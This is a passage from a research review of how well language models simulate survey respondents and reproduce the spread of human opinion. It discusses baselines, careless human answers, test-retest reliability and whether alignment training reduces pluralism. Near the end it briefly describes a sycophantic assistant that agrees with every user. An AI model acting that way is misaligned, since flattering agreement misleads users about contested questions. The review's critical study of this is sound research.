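| City and county | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Black and White | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

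On employment, the model passed the preregistered test, but its error was much larger than that of a prediction of no difference. Its average predicted gap was 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 among people. Part of the excess comes from dividing each predicted gap by the spread of the simulated answers, which was too narrow.

For race and employment, the model was also almost unable to predict which questions would produce the largest gaps. Its correlations were good because it got the direction of the gaps right. If half the gaps are positive and half negative, a model that gets every sign right but guesses the sizes at random has an expected rank correlation of about 0.75. A model could get many of the employment signs right by assuming that unemployed people are generally worse off.

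Other comparisons have found exaggerated gaps. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured how far apart demographic groups were on questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey (WVS). When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, its median gap was 2.3 times the human gap on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. Its answers made the wrong group the most extreme in 50% of GSS comparisons and 72% of WVS comparisons.

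Single answers tend to exaggerate gaps between groups, because a model that always gives the likelier answer turns 55% against 45% into 100% against 0%. But the exaggeration remained when Sonnet stated distributions instead. Its pooled answers on the General Social Survey then had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.017 from people's, yet group membership still explained a median of 10 percentage points more of the variation in its answers than in theirs. Careless respondents could make a model's accurate gaps look exaggerated by shrinking the human ones, but they would have to give more than half of all answers to produce a ratio of 2.3.

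A model can also make groups too similar and still rank them correctly. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models for the average rating that people in each of 90 societies would give to 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in different settings. The models' estimates varied across societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. The estimates also correlated weakly with the survey averages (0.23 to 0.33), but doubling every predicted difference would not have changed these correlations. A benchmark that reports a correlation therefore also needs a measure of scale.

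Rankings hide errors of level in the same way. In Baltimore, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The simulated and human answer distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. These errors matter less for choosing questions than for estimating how many people walk.

### False gaps when one group is more careless

If the groups have different random-answer shares, the uniform part no longer cancels. Suppose the same share $p$ of both groups sincerely says yes to a yes/no question. The recorded gap is then

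$$t_A - t_B = (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)\left(\tfrac12 - p\right).$$

If 12% of group A and 3% of group B answer at random, and the sincere yes share is 10% in both, the survey records yes shares of 14.8% and 11.2%, a false gap of 3.6 points. If the sincere yes share were 12% in group B and still 10% in group A, the recorded gap would have the wrong sign. Differences in carelessness this large are realistic for some opt-in samples.

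False gaps between groups also follow a pattern that a model could learn. The more careless group looks closer to 50% on every question, so a model that predicts slightly flatter answers for that group could get a positive rank correlation without capturing any real disagreement.

The relative error is largest for rare behaviour. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* reports that problematic respondents were 8 to 29 times more likely than others to say they had gargled or drunk bleach solution. A group with more of these respondents would seem to drink more bleach.

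Bad answers can also change who is counted in a group. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* discusses teenagers who jokingly overreport both belonging to minorities and having problems. This creates a link between the two in the data, and a model that correctly predicted no link would lose points.

### Which ceilings detect careless answers

Comparing split halves can't detect any of this, because careless respondents fall into both halves. If one group is more careless, the false gap appears in both halves and so counts as reliable. When both groups are equally careless, the agreement between halves hardly changes. With 10% random answers, a split-half correlation of 0.88 would fall to about 0.86, because the real gaps shrink a little relative to sampling noise.

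Bootstrap floors, such as the one Suh and colleagues calculated for SubPOP, also fail to account for careless answers, because the resampling draws from the same set of answers, including the careless ones.

Repeat interviews can detect random clicking, because someone who clicks at random twice will often give two different answers. Suppose a fixed 10% of people toss a coin both times and everyone else repeats their sincere answer. On a yes/no question, the correlation between the two interviews is 0.90 if sincere respondents are evenly split, but 0.79 if 90% of them say yes. A researcher could use such a correlation to calculate an upper limit on the share of random clickers, but not the exact share, because real changes of mind lower the correlation too. Repeat interviews miss people who say yes to everything, because they give the same careless answers each time.

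*Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* used three rounds of interviews between 2006 and 2014 to estimate the reliability of 293 questions. The estimates exceeded 0.85 for 62 questions and were below 0.40 for 15. Unemployment status and hours worked had lower estimates than most questions about work, but largely because the recession had changed people's circumstances.

A third interview helps to separate change from error. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used a model from the sociologist David Heise for this purpose. If $r_{12}$, $r_{23}$ and $r_{13}$ are the correlations between pairs of interviews, the reliability is

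$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}.$$

Measurement error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, while real change accumulates and so lowers $r_{13}$, the correlation between the first and third interviews, the most. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.56 and the first and third at 0.448, the reliability is 0.70. Someone with only two interviews would have estimated it at 0.56. The model assumes the reliability is the same at each interview and that change between the second and third interviews doesn't depend on earlier opinions.

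Repeat interviews can also expose noise in the simulation. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Researchers often try to fix this with a higher sampling temperature, longer backstories or instructions to be diverse. These changes made each simulated person's answers more random, which looks like an improvement because random answers pull every correlation towards zero. Noise can therefore improve a correlation score, just as hedging can improve a score based on distance between answer distributions.

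On a panel whose members answered again after ten days, the remedies left the Qwen model's test–retest reliability at 33% to 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues then sharpened the simulated answers until they were about as consistent as people's. The error in the correlations, which had been 1.46 to 1.87, rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. (Two human samples differed by 1.10.)

The alternative gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party, such as particular values and views on single issues. It reached an error of 1.68 at 95% of human reliability. Careless respondents are unlikely to explain the original excess, since even the smallest ratio, 1.6, would require more than a third of respondents to answer everything at random.

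### Predictions that need no language model

A model that beats the uniform guess may still do worse than a simple table of past answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared its models with a demographic lookup, which finds earlier respondents with the same demographics and predicts their most common answer. When too few people match, it uses a broader group.

The lookup correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers on the General Social Survey, and the best language model tied with it. A simple logistic regression on the same demographics got 62.2%. In the World Values Survey test where models gave single answers, the lookup got 38.8% right and the models got 17% to 25%. The lookup and the regression both need human answers to the question itself, which a researcher testing a new question doesn't have.

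Bafna and colleagues tried a baseline that predicts each question's results by copying those of the most similarly worded question from 2025. It ranked the means poorly, with a correlation of 0.22 against the model's 0.71, but did better than the zero-shot model on variance (0.43 against 0.31) and ideology (0.35 against 0.08). Matching by wording produced some odd pairs, such as how often people cycle and how often they attend religious services, so a better way of matching questions might make the baseline harder to beat.

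Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and scored the simulated answers on six properties, including distributions, correlations and group effects. The best model scored 0.81. Their baseline was a Gaussian copula, which generates new answers with roughly the same distributions and correlations as a sample. It scored 0.82 using only other employees' answers. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

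The simulation in that study reproduced group differences relatively well. Switching only a simulated person's job role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a human difference of 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. Simulations therefore don't always exaggerate group differences, though they often do.

### Separating the average from the spread

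A distance can also be easier to interpret when it is split into an error in the average answer and an error in how much answers vary. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared the means and standard deviations of human and simulated decisions in nine business experiments, on tasks such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions. For Llama 3.3 70B, too much or too little spread accounted for over 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the experiments. In one experiment on stock orders, people chose a wide range of quantities while the models concentrated on a few. The models still reproduced many of the experiments' effects, because an effect can depend on a difference between averages.

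Random survey answers change both the mean and the standard deviation. For the earlier question where sincere opinion is (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), making 20% of answers random moves the mean on a 0-to-1 scale from 0.14 to 0.21 and the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.31. A model that predicted sincere opinion perfectly would therefore seem to have the wrong mean and too little spread.

In Baltimore, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the human answers. If the simulated variances matched those of sincere opinion, roughly a quarter to a third of the human answers would have to be random to explain the difference. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the model rather than from random human answers. Fine-tuning raised the simulated average to 0.09.

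### When a persona helps

The amount of variation in human answers may also help predict where personas are useful. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, using the questions from four American and German surveys on which people's answers varied most and least. They measured variation with normalised entropy for questions with unordered answer options and, for ordered scales, with a measure that also counts how far answers lie from the mean.

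With personas, the models' pooled answers were closer to the human distribution on questions with high variation, but the models did better without personas on questions with low variation. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that relevant personal details let a model represent real differences between people. They may be right, but some of the gain could come from added variety alone, as with Jang and colleagues' varied prompts.

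Their score compares pooled answers, so it would stay the same even if every simulated answer were assigned to the wrong person. To separate these explanations, one could check whether the personas predicted to say yes match the people who did say yes. Careless answers would weaken that match, whereas in the pooled comparison they make added variety look more useful than it is.

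## Claims that alignment training makes models less pluralistic

The claim that alignment training makes models less pluralistic usually takes the form given in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Alignment here means the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, such as instruction tuning or training on human feedback. Earlier work on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA had found that aligned models put most of their probability on one or two options. Sorensen and colleagues defined the pluralism that such models might be losing, then compared several base models with their aligned versions.

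### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses a made-up question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, half of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer, which here means all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a perspective on request. If it is told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, it answers as someone with that priority would. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as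 often as a chosen population does, so over many conversations it favours broad expansion half the time.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. If it lays out all three positions every time, it is Overton-pluralistic, but because it never picks an answer, it has no distribution to compare with the residents'. The 2024 experiments tested only distributional pluralism, and the hypothesis was that current alignment techniques *can* reduce it, which is a much narrower claim than "alignment makes models less pluralistic". Alignment may even help with Overton pluralism, since assistants' longer replies often mention several views, according to earlier work cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

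### The 2024 comparison

Sorensen and colleagues used 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that both Americans and Japanese had answered, and also scored the models against German answers. They added the 120 items of the Machine Personality Inventory, which asks how accurately statements such as "Make friends easily" describe the respondent. They took the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters and measured their Jensen–Shannon distance from the distribution of human answers.

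The base model's answers were closer to people's in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality items. Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the two GPT-3 versions they tested were the same model before and after alignment training. The table shows the results for the United States, where the human answers had an average entropy of 0.99 (not normalised).

| Model | Entropy | Distance from US answers | Distance after shuffling |
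| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, base | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Alpaca (tuned LLaMA) | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tulu (tuned LLaMA) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
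| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

All five base models gave flatter answer distributions than the American public, and every aligned model except Alpaca gave sharper ones. Across the 11 models, the correlation between entropy and distance from the public's answers is −0.90, so a model's entropy alone predicts its score well. The clearest exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was about 0.07 closer to the public than its entropy would suggest, so it probably contained more information about Americans' opinions than the other aligned models did.

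The last column comes from an appendix check in which Sorensen and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the options. Shuffling keeps the entropy but destroys any information about which option people prefer. By my count from their tables, the shuffled base model still beat the unshuffled aligned model in 17 of the 24 comparisons. The average gap between base and aligned models was 0.11 before shuffling and 0.14 after. Flatness alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one they found.

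Sorensen and colleagues conclude that entropy explains some of the similarity, that something else may contribute, and that the question needs more work. Shuffling also preserves information about which questions divide people. If a base model gives flat answers on divisive questions and sharp answers where people agree, it will still do so after shuffling.

### Missing baselines

Neither the main results nor the shuffled ones include a uniform guess, but we can estimate its score. If the published entropies use natural logarithms, a four-option question whose answers split 61/25/10/4 has about the average entropy of the American answers. The distance between a uniform guess and that split would be 0.31, or 0.38 if calculated with base-2 logarithms. The base models scored between 0.36 and 0.43, so they may have done no better than a uniform guess.

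This estimate depends on the number of options, but the shuffled scores provide a second check. Averaging a prediction over all possible shuffles gives the uniform guess. Because Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex, the uniform guess can't be further from the target than the shuffled predictions are on average. It should score no worse than roughly 0.45 to 0.50 (the square root makes the limit inexact), which is better than four of the six aligned models.

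A footnote also compares the American and Japanese answers with each other. They were 0.26 apart, while the models' distances from the Japanese answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, so copying the Americans' answers would have predicted the Japanese ones better than any of the models did.

The prompting method may have flattened the predictions further. Each prompt began with three example questions with randomly chosen answers, and Sorensen and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over five such prompts. If a base model tends to copy an answer letter from the examples, averaging spreads its probability over several letters.

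### Spectrum Tuning

A year later, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. It again used the probabilities of the valid answers, but scored them by Jensen–Shannon divergence without the square root. The base models averaged 0.083 and the instruction-tuned models 0.228. The tuned version was worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama, whose tuned version better predicted random draws from an urn, although the paper reports that tuned models did worse on all tasks. It attributes much of the gap to the tuned models' "low-entropy, spiky distributions".

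Spectrum Tuning is Sorensen and colleagues' attempt to repair this. They train the model on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as predicting one person's survey responses or drawing numbers from a distribution, and hold back the rest for testing. Each training sequence has a task description followed by examples in random order, and the model is trained only to predict the outputs. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. It can then use earlier outputs to narrow its later predictions. Training lasts a single pass through the data, since repeated passes would encourage the model to memorise particular answers.

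Spectrum Tuning reduced the base models' average divergence from 0.083 to 0.069. It beat the base model in ten comparisons, tied in ten and lost in one. It also raised the share of probability placed on valid answers from about half to over 90%, but the scores don't reflect this increase because the scoring method rescales the probabilities.

The main table of divergences again does not include a uniform guess. One of its datasets is the book ratings discussed earlier, on which Meister and colleagues' uniform guess had a total variation distance of 0.223, or a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. The base models scored 0.061 to 0.088 on the book ratings and the Spectrum-tuned models 0.046 to 0.070, so Spectrum tuning may have brought the models only about level with the uniform guess.

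Two of the other measures are harder for a flat model to do well on. The first counts how many distinct valid answers a model gives in 100 attempts at a task whose answers a program can check. Given only a description of the task, Gemma produced 40.5 after Spectrum Tuning and 6.2 after ordinary instruction tuning. The base models' answers varied widely, but fewer than a fifth of them were valid.

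Sorensen and colleagues also tested in-context steerability, the ability to adjust to examples in the prompt. For example, they might show a model some of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and ask it to predict the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first, so flattening a prediction can't improve it, and the lower accuracy therefore reflects some real loss of ability.

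The decline after instruction tuning looks much smaller in accuracy than in log score. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, while its average log score penalty rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Most of that increase must come from overconfidence, because the tuned model picked the right answer almost as often.

### Two explanations for the base models' scores

A base model might score better than an aligned one because it captures more of how people differ, or because its predictions are flatter and the target distributions are also fairly flat. Both explanations could be true, but they predict different results.

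| Test | If the base model knows more | If the base model is only flatter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy across questions | Rises where people disagree and falls where they agree | Stays about the same |
| Differences between named groups | Base model predicts them better | Base model predicts them no better |
| Aligned model flattened to the same entropy | Still does worse | Catches up |

The census experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests that base models give flat answers whatever the question, since the entropy of option-letter probabilities depended much more on the model than on the question. The 2024 comparison reports the distribution of each model's entropies but doesn't compare them with the entropies of people's answers to the same questions. The entropy tradeoff in SimBench can't show whether base models are flat on every question, because it would appear whether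 or not they were.

There is less evidence on groups. The 2024 prompts named no country, so each model made a single prediction that Sorensen and colleagues scored against all three countries. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) added each participant's age, nationality, education and other details to transcripts of psychology experiments. This made almost no difference to how well either base or tuned models predicted individual responses, which counts against the idea that base models make better use of demographic information, at least for predicting individuals. But Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models reproduced much of the real difference between groups when they answered economic questions in free text, so base models don't always just produce flat distributions.

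Nobody seems to have run the third test in full by comparing a base model with a flattened version of its aligned counterpart. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested only the flattening, on OpinionQA. The model's average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.17 with a single temperature for all questions, and to 0.11 with a separate temperature for each. The starting model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which is already aligned, although Jo calls it the base model, and Jo did not compare it with a pretrained version. Jo also set the separate temperatures using the human answers to the questions being scored. The 0.17 is close to the 0.178 that the uniform guess scored on Suh and colleagues' selection of OpinionQA questions, so the single temperature may have added little except hedging.

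Kambhatla and colleagues applied their regressions to OLMo 2 before and after post-training. On two of three surveys, the correction improved the post-trained versions' predictions much more than the base model's, as we would expect if the aligned models' main problem was that their predicted distributions were too sharp.

The most informative result comes from the ablations for Spectrum Tuning, in which Sorensen and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The average divergence after Spectrum Tuning was 0.069 whether they started from the base models or the instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning had therefore not permanently destroyed the knowledge the task requires. Either the models still had it, or about 39,000 training sequences were enough to restore it.

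Still, sharpness is only part of the explanation. Binz and colleagues scored the models on a held-out part of a dataset that covers 208,021 participants, using the log score for each person's actual responses. Tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison, and the gap widened from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5. The average effects were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of tuning. If tuning had only made the predictions sharper, their top choices would have been right as often as before, but accuracy also fell.

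In these transcripts, a model sees everything the participant did earlier in the session. Tuning could therefore be weakening the model's ability to follow one person's behaviour from examples, as in the steerability tests, rather than its knowledge of what the public thinks. I think most of the gap in divergence comes from sharpness, and a smaller part from a real loss of ability to adapt to examples. The comparisons so far give little reason to think base models know more about public opinion.

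### Flat answers on settled questions

High entropy can still be defended as the fair response to real disagreement. When a country is split on an issue, an assistant that always gives the same side's answer repeats one view to millions of people, while one that varies its answers gives other views some chance of appearing. Recent results partly support this argument. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated people run on GPT-6-sol answered a ranked-choice question on housing from a real survey. Of these, 98.8% ranked dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of human respondents. Across seven survey questions, shuffling the options did not reduce the average error, which stayed above 30 percentage points.

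But if a model's predictions are equally flat on every question, they don't reflect how much people disagree. When 60% of people agree with a statement and 40% don't, a 50/50 prediction gives the minority 1.25 times its real share, but when 95% agree, it gives the minority ten times its share. In the second case, the prediction matches neither the whole population nor any group in it with a clear view. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that high entropy can come from real disagreement or from uncertainty with no basis in what people think.

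*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Over ten attempts per question, the base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers and the tuned model gave 3.58. However, the method groups answers by shared pairs of words, so it can count two replies as distinct when they state the same fact in different words. The base model's variety may be mostly in its wording. The census question about giving birth in the past year is better evidence, because the model chooses between fixed options and nearly everyone answers "No".

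### Which answers should a model match?

Even a perfect measure of distance needs a target, and researchers can reasonably disagree about what it should be.

One option is to match the answers as recorded, because anyone who cleans a survey has to decide whose answers count, and that is hard to do neutrally. *SurveyMan* (2014), a system for designing and checking online surveys, gives each respondent an entropy-based score that depends on how common their answers are in the sample. It reports those whose scores fall outside a 95% interval as possibly inattentive. Judging attention by other people's answers risks flagging a sincere person with an unusual combination of views. Trap questions flag some ethnic groups more than others, and in Mercer's test all three screening methods made the estimate of the 2024 vote less accurate. The recorded answers are also what a pollster will get next time.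 Binz and colleagues want models to mimic people's errors and variance too, because a simulated student who never makes careless mistakes is of little use for planning lessons.

Recorded answers also involve judgement. Pollsters weight them, benchmarks drop refusals or score them separately, and researchers choose whether to keep or remove careless answers.

The case for matching sincere opinion is strongest where false answers do harm. A model trained to match the opt-in poll on the Holocaust described earlier would, when answering as a young American, agree one time in five that the Holocaust is a myth. This would unfairly portray young Americans as prone to Holocaust denial because some respondents answered carelessly. Answers given without reading the questions don't express views that deserve representation.

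Sincere opinion can't be observed directly, so a researcher has to estimate the share of careless answers and how they are spread over the options. Converse's respondents with no settled view make this harder, because their answers are neither clearly sincere nor clearly careless. The dispute can matter a great deal for opt-in data, but it hardly matters for probability panels, where about 1% of respondents are bogus and the two targets are nearly the same.

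A third position is that an assistant shouldn't try to match a population. Sorensen and colleagues themselves point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that it isn't clear which population a general assistant should match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that recorded opinions partly reflect social inequality, and that a model that copies them may reproduce that inequality while seeming neutral.

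Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) extend this objection in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, arguing that a user sees only the replies to their own messages, not the model's overall distribution. Suppose an assistant agrees with every user. If 60% of its users support a policy and 40% oppose it, its answers will split 60/40 and match its users' views perfectly, but no user will have heard a different opinion from it. Vishwarupe and colleagues would judge an assistant by whether, within a conversation, it makes clear that a question is contested, and whether it changes its position for good reasons or just because the user insists.

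For assistants, the loss of distributional pluralism seems to matter less than the letter probabilities suggest. Someone who asks about car-free streets is better served by hearing all three positions, and roughly how many people hold each, than by a sampled answer that gives three users in ten only the case for exemptions. To provide this, a model must be able to estimate the distribution, but it doesn't have to sample its answers from it. Aligned models already do much better at stating percentages than at sampling answers. The loss matters more for researchers who use models as simulated respondents, because they need individual answers to vary as people's do. The distribution they need to match depends on whether they are rehearsing a survey or studying opinion.

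### What a report of distributional pluralism must contain

A report should first name its population and target. It should give the survey's name, date and wording, how the pollster recruited respondents, any weights, how the researchers treated refusals and careless answers, and the number of respondents in each distribution. A claim about "internet users" needs data on internet users, which the national surveys in the 2024 comparison don't provide.

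Studies should test base and aligned models with the same answer method, or ideally with the same several methods. If a method uses option letters, the study should report the order of the options and the share of probability on valid answers before rescaling. The Spectrum Tuning figures show how much information rescaling can hide.

Studies should specify exactly which distance measure they use, including whether it takes the square root and the base of its logarithm. A single measure isn't enough. Giarimpampa and colleagues found that models looked close to human experts by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most of them fitted poorly by a score based on the chi-squared statistic. Wu and Bodhwani give a simpler example. If people split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0, the total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model gives zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose.

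Every table of distances should include the uniform guess and a human floor on the same questions. The uniform guess is important when comparing topics as well as models. Shankar and colleagues, for instance, conclude that models represent Asian publics reasonably well on broad social issues but poorly on religion. Scoring a uniform guess on both sets of questions would show how much of that difference comes from how evenly people's answers are spread.

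Researchers who claim that a model represents disagreement need to plot the entropy of its predictions against the entropy of people's answers for each question, and include questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Those who claim that alignment removed this ability also need to run the flattening test, and choose the temperature without using the test answers.

Supporting a claim about groups requires results for each group. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and a model predicts the reverse. If the groups are the same size, the model's predictions average to the correct 50% for the whole population, but they are off by 60 percentage points for each group.

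They also propose measuring steering by how much closer a model's answers come to a group's when the prompt names that group. A model can score well on this measure by hedging too. If naming any group makes an overconfident model spread its probability more evenly across the answers, its predictions will move closer to the answers of most groups whose members disagree. Reported results should therefore show that naming a group brings the model's answers closer to that group's than naming a different group does.
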